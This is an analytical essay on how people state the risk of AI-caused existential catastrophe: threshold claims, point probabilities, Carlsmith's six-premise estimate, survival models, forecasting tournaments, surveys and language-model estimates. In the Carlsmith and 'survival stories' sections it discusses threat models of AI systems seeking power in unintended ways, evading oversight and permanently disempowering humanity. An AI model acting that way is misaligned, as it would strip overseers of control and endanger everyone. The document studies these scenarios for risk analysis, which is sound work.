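# Calling a catastrophic risk "unacceptably high" instead of giving a single probability

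## What it means to call a catastrophic risk unacceptably high

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who think one could happen, whether through artificial intelligence (AI), a physics experiment or an engineered disease, often express the risk as a single probability, and sometimes as a range. Someone who calls the risk "unacceptably high" judges that it exceeds what anyone should accept, but leaves its exact size open.

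Suppose an analyst has spent a year studying whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Her best guess is 5%. Her estimate ranges from 0.1% to 40% under more optimistic and more pessimistic assumptions, and she knows of no respectable argument for going below 0.1%. She also believes that nobody should run a risk of this kind if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) over the period. Her best guess and range match those in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), though Carlsmith later raised his estimate above 10%. The 1 in 10,000 limit is invented for this example. The analyst can truthfully report her beliefs in four ways.

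If she writes "5%", she gives a point probability, a single number for the chance of an event, with no range. The number is her credence, which is her degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Readers can multiply it by the lives at stake, compare it with a colleague's figure, or work out which bets she ought to take. But they cannot tell how firmly she holds it, because an insurer's 5% drawn from decades of claims looks the same as a 5% that was 1% last week. They also cannot tell whether she thinks a 5% risk is tolerable.

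The range "between 0.1% and 40%" shows how uncertain she is, since the top is 400 times the bottom. But it leaves out her best guess, and readers may supply their own, perhaps the midpoint of 20%, which is four times hers. She also needs to explain the ends of the range, which could be the limits of what the evidence permits or only the results of the most extreme assumptions she happened to try.

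"At least 0.1%" is easier to defend than a single estimate, since the writer has to argue only for the floor. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this in 2016, putting the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at no less than 10% with moderate robustness, and no less than 1% with high robustness. In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter granted that such a floor is enough to justify the actions its author has in mind, but complained that readers never learn the actual estimate and anchor on the lowest figure. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, has a similar worry about calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because the word suggests "very small" and his own figure is about 10%.

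A person who calls a catastrophic risk "unacceptably high" is saying that somebody ought to reduce it or refuse to run it, but not how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely could use the phrase, and so could someone who thinks it is 0.1% likely. Readers also cannot check the judgment unless the speaker states the highest risk they would accept and why.

### The parts of a threshold statement

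A risk threshold is a likelihood and severity of harm above which people do not accept the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes such thresholds similarly in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), as a probability estimate combined with a magnitude of harm, such as a number of deaths. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They distinguish this from a capability threshold, a level of AI ability beyond which developers or regulators deem a system too risky. Capability thresholds are more common in AI policy, and the word "threshold" alone can mean either.

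A threshold statement, then, is a report of which side of a risk threshold a risk lies on, without its exact size. The analyst's "unacceptably high" is shorthand for one. Spelled out, it needs an event E, a period T, a threshold t, and a set of probabilities P, meaning all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. Her claim is:

for every p in P, p(E within T) > t

The inequality has to hold for every probability in the set, so only the lowest one matters. Hers is 0.1%, ten times her threshold of 0.01%. She could raise the top of the range from 40% to 80%, or drop her best guess, and her conclusion would not change. The main advantage of this kind of claim is that an analyst can be very unsure of the probability and still be sure whether it exceeds the threshold.

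The analyst can no longer call the risk unacceptably high if even one probability below 0.01% belongs in P. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at less than 0.01%. The analyst has to give a reason for leaving his figure out or withdraw the claim. Her claim therefore depends heavily on which probabilities she takes seriously, and she cannot justify that choice by citing her own confidence.

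What belongs in P depends on evidence, but setting the threshold t requires value judgments about how bad the harm would be, who would bear it, who agreed to bear it, and what people stand to gain in exchange. Research into AI systems cannot determine t by itself. Growiec and Prettner keep the two questions separate. They call estimating the probability daunting, then ask what the highest probability is that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. A threshold statement combines a factual judgment with a value judgment, and the word "unacceptable" can obscure the fact that it contains both.

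People can agree about P and disagree about t. Growiec and Prettner remark that the AI company heads Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI) have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10 to 25% and have kept building AI. This does not prove that they find such a risk acceptable. Anthropic has argued, as Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* recounts, that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. A person can consistently believe that the world should not run a risk and that withdrawing alone would not reduce it. But they did not decide whether to keep building from the probability alone, and a listener who hears only "10%" or only "unacceptable" may not know whether they disagree with the speaker about the evidence or about how much risk people should accept.

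### Why the event and the period matter

People informally use p(doom) to mean their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the catastrophe they have in mind may be extinction, permanent disempowerment (humanity survives but loses control of its future for good) or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the time period and conditions also vary. One person means the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, another means the chance over 80 to 200 years, and a third means the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds an AI more capable than any human, assuming someone does.

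The same probability implies a yearly risk about ten times as high if it covers a decade instead of a century. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate as 10%, but for an existential catastrophe by 2120. If the danger were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, and 10% over a hundred years about 0.105% a year. At the higher rate, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant, because the systems change, so no formula reliably converts one forecast into the other. Hubinger himself said that the risk from the models available today is low, which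 is consistent with his forecast because the decade he had in mind includes systems that do not exist yet.

A risk threshold also needs a stated time period. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a total risk of about 1% over a century. Comparing a probability for the whole century with the yearly limit therefore makes the risk look about 100 times worse, relative to the limit, than it is.

Conditions also make estimates harder to compare. AI Impacts lists two estimates from Ord in the same year. His overall figure is 10%, and he gives a 20% chance that humanity does not survive in charge of its future if someone creates an intelligence greater than ours this century. For the researcher Rohin Shah, the table lists 5% for an existential risk from AI and 33 to 70% for extinction if literally nobody tries to address the problem. A reader could mistake these differences for changes of mind.

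A probability also depends on which event it refers to. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's probability of extinction can never be higher than their probability of existential catastrophe over the same period, and it may be far lower. In an example from a comment under King's essay, Alice and Bob misunderstand each other because neither says which event they mean. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who takes "doom" to mean that AI kills everyone, answers with 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but accepts it as a consequence of going ahead. Alice concludes from his 5% that he thinks disempowerment is improbable, when they almost agree about what will happen and disagree about whether to accept it.

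### Above the threshold, not shown to be below it, and high

Saying that a risk is above the threshold is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has shown it to be below, though the two are easy to confuse. The analyst can make the stronger claim because her range starts at 0.1% and the threshold is 0.01%. A colleague whose evidence leaves open everything from 0.001% to 1% can say only that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptable, because part of his range is below the threshold.

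The weaker claim, that a risk has not been shown to be acceptable, is much easier to support, since ignorance is enough. It holds for almost any new and untested technology that could conceivably lead to disaster, until somebody rules the disaster out. It may still be a good reason to wait, but that depends on who should carry the burden of proof, and the colleague has to defend his judgement on that separately. If he writes "unacceptably high" when he means "not shown to be acceptable", he claims knowledge that he does not have.

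Neither claim implies that the risk is high in the ordinary sense of something like "likely", or at least "well worth betting on". A chance of one in a thousand is low in that sense, and a sensible person planning a holiday would ignore it. Yet a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is ten times the analyst's limit. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

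A risk can be unacceptably high even when the harm is unlikely. According to the OECD's account of talks on AI risk thresholds, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. An aircraft with a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure per hour would exceed that limit a thousandfold, although a crash on its next flight would still be unlikely. Conversely, a patient may accept a 10% chance of dying in an operation, which is high in the ordinary sense, because the disease is worse.

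An analyst can call the risk of an AI catastrophe unacceptably high without predicting one, and may be 95% confident that none will occur.

### Who speaks in which way

Safety regulators have long described risks as acceptable or unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules, which class a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as "unacceptable", and the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where the wording was "intolerable". Some AI researchers now use similar language. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons that deploying dangerous models that could evade human control is "not acceptable". He gave no probability for this in the remarks collected in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In an interview with NDTV, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked governments to set acceptable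 levels of risk for each type of consequence.

Other well-known warnings contain neither a number nor a limit. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) calls for the danger to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to publish percentages, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These warnings are serious, but they are not threshold statements, because a reader cannot tell from them how much risk would be too much.

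Carlsmith prefers numbers, even ones he calls unstable, because he thinks they convey his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and let other people disagree with him productively. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends full probability distributions, which assign a weight to each possible value. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate". Figures like his had circulated among specialists for years before reaching a mass audience in September 2026, in what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes as an online panic.

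Numerical estimates also have critics. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against basing policy on them, and Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Someone who rejects numbers may also reject threshold statements, because evidence too poor to support any estimate may also be too poor to show that the risk exceeds a limit. King would give people who are comfortable with probability an exact description of the event and the period, and would use ordinary sentences such as "It's risky" for everyone else.

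## Testing whether a single probability can be relied on

A probability of catastrophe usually comes from a calculation or a chain of reasoning about how events could unfold. Either can contain a mistake that its makers missed, and the published number seldom allows for this. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument or model behind an estimate is sound. It differs from doubt about the model's inputs, which people can explore by trying other values.

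### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and conclude that its probability is one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, they have found the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of the catastrophe itself must also consider the case where the argument fails. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

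P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X given A, which is the scientists' one in a billion. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again at one in a thousand. The sum is

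0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly move. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible leaves the second half of the sum in place, because the proof may be wrong.

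One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often scientific papers are seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. People also make mistakes in calculations. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases, although lives depend on it, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

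Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument by looking separately at its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are. If each has a 99% chance of being sound, given that the others are, the argument has a 97% chance. Adding a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example would fall from one in a million to about two in a billion.

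Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed can raise or lower the probability, depending on the argument's own estimate. In the formula, P(X) is a weighted average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, so it lies between them. If the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, practically any figure for the flawed case is higher and raises the average, whereas if it puts the risk near certainty, the flawed case lowers the average.

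A moderate estimate can move either way. Take a model that yields 5%, and a reader who thinks it has an even chance of being sound. If r is the risk in the case where the model is wrong, then

P(X) = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × r = 2.5% + r/2

The total is 2.5% if r is zero, stays at 5% if r is 5%, and rises to 27.5% if r is 50%. The reader has to supply r herself, because a model contains no information about the case in which it is wrong.

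Ord and colleagues think that correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed makes little difference to moderate risks, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. This holds when the argument is almost certainly sound. Forecasts of what AI will do over several decades are much less reliable, so doubt about the model can matter more than anything in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith arrived at his estimate of about 5% by splitting one possible route to catastrophe into six steps. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. The danger is that they could seek power in ways nobody intended and that people could permanently lose control of them. He gives a credence for each step, assuming the earlier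 steps have happened, then multiplies the six together. The last two columns of the table show the result if every credence is a fifth lower or a fifth higher, each capped at 100%.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's credence | A fifth lower | A fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 52% | 78% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 64% | 96% |
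| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 52% | 78% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76% | 100% |
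| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.3%** | **13.5%** |

Carlsmith's credences are judgements, and he gives reasons for them. He puts the second premise at 80% rather than higher because collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work. For the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, though people may not heed them. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

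A change of a fifth in each credence is small, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that the credence in the third premise should be 40% rather than 48%. Yet the changes compound, so the highest result in the table is ten times the lowest. Carlsmith got his range of 0.1% to 40% from similar tests, using low-end and high-end credences. Halving all six of his credences lowers the total to 0.08%, and a credence of 86% in every premise raises it to 40%. He writes that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Raising every credence by a seventh would be enough to produce the higher estimate he gave in May 2022.

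The table assumes that all six errors go in the same direction, but errors in different premises may cancel out. When Carlsmith drew the credences at random from ranges, the results varied less. He warns that this method misses some of the ways errors are correlated.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates built a statistical model of the uncertainty in each step and concluded that this uncertainty shifts the results towards low risk, because one low number makes the whole product low. But the average can be much higher than the typical result. Suppose an argument has two premises, and the right credence for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. It is usually 9% or less, but its average is 25%, the same as if both credences were 50%. If the two credences are always high together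 or low together, the average rises to 41%. Someone who needs one credence for the conclusion should use the average.

### Whether long chains of premises push the answer down

Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, thought its conclusion was much too confident. The report's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 implies a 95% chance that no catastrophe of this kind happens by then. Bensinger thought that a careful study of a true claim should not end with 94 or 95% confidence that it is false, and he suspected the method was at fault. The suspected error is called the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything, so each added premise lowers the overall probability, whether or not the conclusion is true. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 26% after six premises, 11% after ten and about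 1% after twenty.

A long chain of premises can mislead in two other ways. First, people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A credence for the fifth premise should take into account how different the world would be if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Second, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives that the second premise requires.

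Carlsmith lists these possible biases himself, but he replies that a short argument has the opposite problem, since it can obscure how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He also wrote a version whose premises described ways of avoiding catastrophe. The answers agree closely, but he admits that he made them consistent and that he had grown used to thinking in six steps, so the agreement proves little. A better test would give the long and short versions to different people.

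Carlsmith told Bensinger that he did not think scenarios outside the premises made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be about 10%. He also doubted that many critics would accept his six credences and object only to multiplying them. He expected most disagreement to be about the premises themselves.

A forecaster in the same discussion wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though he had never used more than four. He thought that doing so in geopolitics corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that people can also err in the other direction by listing several routes to disaster, finding none too improbable, and concluding that disaster is likely.

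How the question is framed may matter as much as the number of steps. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing leads people to estimates that are too low, because they consider how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe, as if humanity were safe unless six things happen. Eli prefers to ask how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which assumes that it still has to do something to become safe.

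### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival. They describe four ways in which humanity could come through:

- a technical plateau, where scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful
- a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment, where extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
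- oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity

Destruction happens only if all four ways of surviving fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. A strong optimist who gives each way a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have failed gets 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. A pessimist who gives each 10% gets 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, which is 6,561 times as high. Even odds at every stage give 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also try two less uniform sets of numbers, one favouring alignment, which gives 21.6%, and one favouring a ban, which gives 47.9%.

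These figures cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so they can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's figure for 2070. The arithmetic has the same form, though, because humanity could survive by any one of Carlsmith's premises being false. His 65% for the first premise leaves a 35% chance that nobody can build dangerous systems by 2070. The two approaches differ in which claims a person has to defend. Carlsmith's readers may find each step towards disaster speculative and give it a lower probability. Readers of the survival paper have to say which way of surviving they are counting on, and may find that speculative too.

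Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that the risk is at least 5% or so. If there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Alignment or oversight must then succeed more than 75% of the time to keep the total risk below 5%. They think such confidence is hard to justify, since AI companies are racing each other, powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to be almost perfect for a very long time. Someone who gives a plateau a 99% chance can avoid the conclusion, but has to justify that estimate. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be other ways to survive, each of which would lower the probability of destruction.

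The structure of a model can matter even when the numbers stay the same. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, four probabilities combine differently:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI capable of transforming the economy arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The two terms are two routes to disaster after a takeover, since people are safe only if the AI is both well aligned and willing to accept correction. If all four probabilities are 50%, the formula gives 18.75%, three times the 6.25% that the survival model gives with four 50% chances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against putting every kind of danger into one equation. Misaligned AI, misuse by people, failures within organisations and reckless competition have different causes, even though they can make each other worse.

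### Whether any method can support an estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways of persuading a sceptic that a probability is right, and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is inductive, by counting what happened in similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers, and choosing a slightly different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

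The deductive way is to work the probability out from a theory that everyone trusts. Scientists can do something like this for asteroids, but for few other catastrophes. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to its energy and its energy to the damage, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. No comparable theory covers the progress of technology or the behaviour of governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that laboratory research can establish that AI systems fail in particular ways, but that this alone does not establish a probability of extinction.

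That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which they call the best exercise of its kind. Over several months, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, estimated long-term risks and tried to change each other's minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows:

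| Group | Lower quarter ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read off the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert near the top of the table and a superforecaster near the bottom differ by a factor of at least 100, after months of argument with money at stake. Few people changed their minds. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly stories about what AI might do, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in them. They also discuss the problem of the flawed argument. A careful forecaster should allow for the possibility that her model is wrong, but she can't use any model to estimate how likely that is or how high the risk would then be, so her adjusted estimate is a guess again.

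Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates run high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about himself, since most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that there are also reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set these aside because they think people who use high estimates to argue for restricting AI have to justify them. That argument is about what governments owe the public, and isn't evidence of whether the estimates are too high or too low.

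### What a track record can reveal

People trust weather forecasters without following their reasoning because it usually rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. A forecaster of AI risk might hope for the same trust. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that people could not tell from a good record whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Both forecast a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a scoring rule rewards each forecast according to the probability it gave to what happened. F is the better forecaster, but how many events would it take to show this from the scores with 95% confidence?

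Telling F from G takes about a hundred million events on the logarithmic rule and about a trillion on the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. G's floor is ε = 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total, and G loses about ε on each of those on the logarithmic rule. F's average advantage is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that, but averaging over N events shrinks its effect in proportion to 1/√N. N therefore has to reach about 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, to bring the effect of luck down to the size of F's advantage. On the Brier rule F's advantage is about ε³, so N has to reach about 1/ε⁶, or 10¹².

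The huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events, so that luck affects each of them separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical wherever they agreed, and roughly a hundred thousand events would be enough on the logarithmic rule. If all of those events had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. The argument is also much weaker against an estimate of 10% than against one of 1%, because 1/ε⁴ is only ten thousand for a forecaster who never goes below 10%.

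However, nobody can test forecasters on a thousand past extinction risks, and success in forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to AI. Scoring rules may even encourage exaggeration. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who put 0% on something that then happens, but only a tiny one to a forecaster who put 1% on something that had no chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who is unsure where in a range the risk lies does best to report a figure near the top.

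Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from the tournament's 169 participants with the outcomes of 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The experts did better on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than most people had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given these outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

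Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who relies on such estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The results weaken that advice, because a group that underestimated how fast AI would improve may also have underestimated the danger. But the superforecasters could still be right that humanity will cope, even though they were wrong about test scores.

### What follows if the estimates are unreliable

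One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the estimates are useful even if nobody can check them. Numbers show where people disagree, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for giving them, and they also let readers follow how opinion changes with the evidence. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. The case had no close precedent, and the newspapers were divided. Forecasters can also say in advance which events would change their minds. If a large cyberattack by AI would raise one person's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another's only from 10% to 10.2%, they evidently expect quite different things from the next few years.

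This is a good reason to make forecasts, but a weaker reason to rely on any particular figure. The Ukraine question asked about an invasion before 2023, so it covered only about a year, and relevant news kept arriving. Someone forecasting the year 2100 gets much less help from each month's news, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

A more direct reply is that an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high. Evidence that an estimate of 10% has no solid basis is not evidence that the true risk is 0.01%. Bensinger wrote in a comment on Carlsmith, "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism." A reader made a similar point to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan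 and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted the policies to also do some good if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published figures should not be trusted the way an insurer's are, but their evidence does not show whether the figures are too high or too low. The argument about selection is a reason to lower them, and the forecasters' surprise at AI's progress is a less direct reason to raise them.

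### Surveys and newer estimates

Asking more people does not solve the problem if they share the same biases, but surveys do show how far opinions differ and how much the results depend on who answers. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

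Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers answered, and the rest may have thought differently. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned three versions of the extinction question, and every version had a median of 5% or 10%, which suggests that the exact wording made little difference. But this test cannot show how the researchers who didn't take part would have answered.

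*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which a different audience answered nearly the same question very differently. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event on the subject, AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey, and the question had a new parenthesis about AI developing "unimpeded". Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed.

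Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were very different from the headlines about doom. This need not contradict a median of 5%, since a person can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about problems that already exist.

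Individual estimates from 2026 go much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50% but gave no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither figure comes with a method that an outsider could check.

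The most recent panel forecast is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. These figures are for a disaster far smaller than extinction, though a newspaper could easily report them as "experts expect an AI catastrophe". The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, the reverse of the two groups' positions on extinction in 2022.

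### Whether agreement among language models is evidence

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10.0%. The models agreed more closely than the human researchers, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the models' answers were loss of control over AI.

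Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same answer independently. If 241 scientists measured the same distance with different instruments and all got about 10 metres, few people would doubt the result. But language models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and developers train them further to answer in acceptable ways. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

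A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If every pair among n estimates has errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.5, the 241 models are worth two. With ρ at 0.9, they are worth little more than one. Nobody knows the true value of ρ, and the narrow spread of the answers cannot reveal it, because models that had all copied the same mistake would agree just as closely.

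Simple copying does not seem to explain two of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's answer rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models also gave a higher upper limit when they reasoned for longer, though their best guess barely changed. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may only have absorbed more of what worried people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing this by training models without the published estimates and seeing whether they still answer 10%.

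## Stating the uncertainty without a single number

After tests like these, the analyst may not trust her 5% enough to publish it alone. She can still report what she knows about the risk in several other forms, which differ in how much she would have to defend.

### What each form commits the speaker to

Someone who gives the interval "0.1% to 40%" rejects every figure outside it but makes no claim about which figures inside it are more likely, not even that the middle is more likely than the ends. If she gives only the lower bound, she claims only that the risk is at least 0.1%.

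A set of probabilities can hold information that intervals lose. Suppose a forecaster finds two accounts of the future credible. On one, the risk is 2% if governments regulate AI and 4% if they don't. On the other, it is 10% with regulation and 20% without. If she reports intervals, the risk is 2% to 10% with regulation and 4% to 20% without, and because these overlap, readers cannot tell whether regulation helps. If she reports each account's pair of probabilities, they can see that regulation halves the risk on both. A set can also leave out moderate values if she thinks the risk is either tiny or large.

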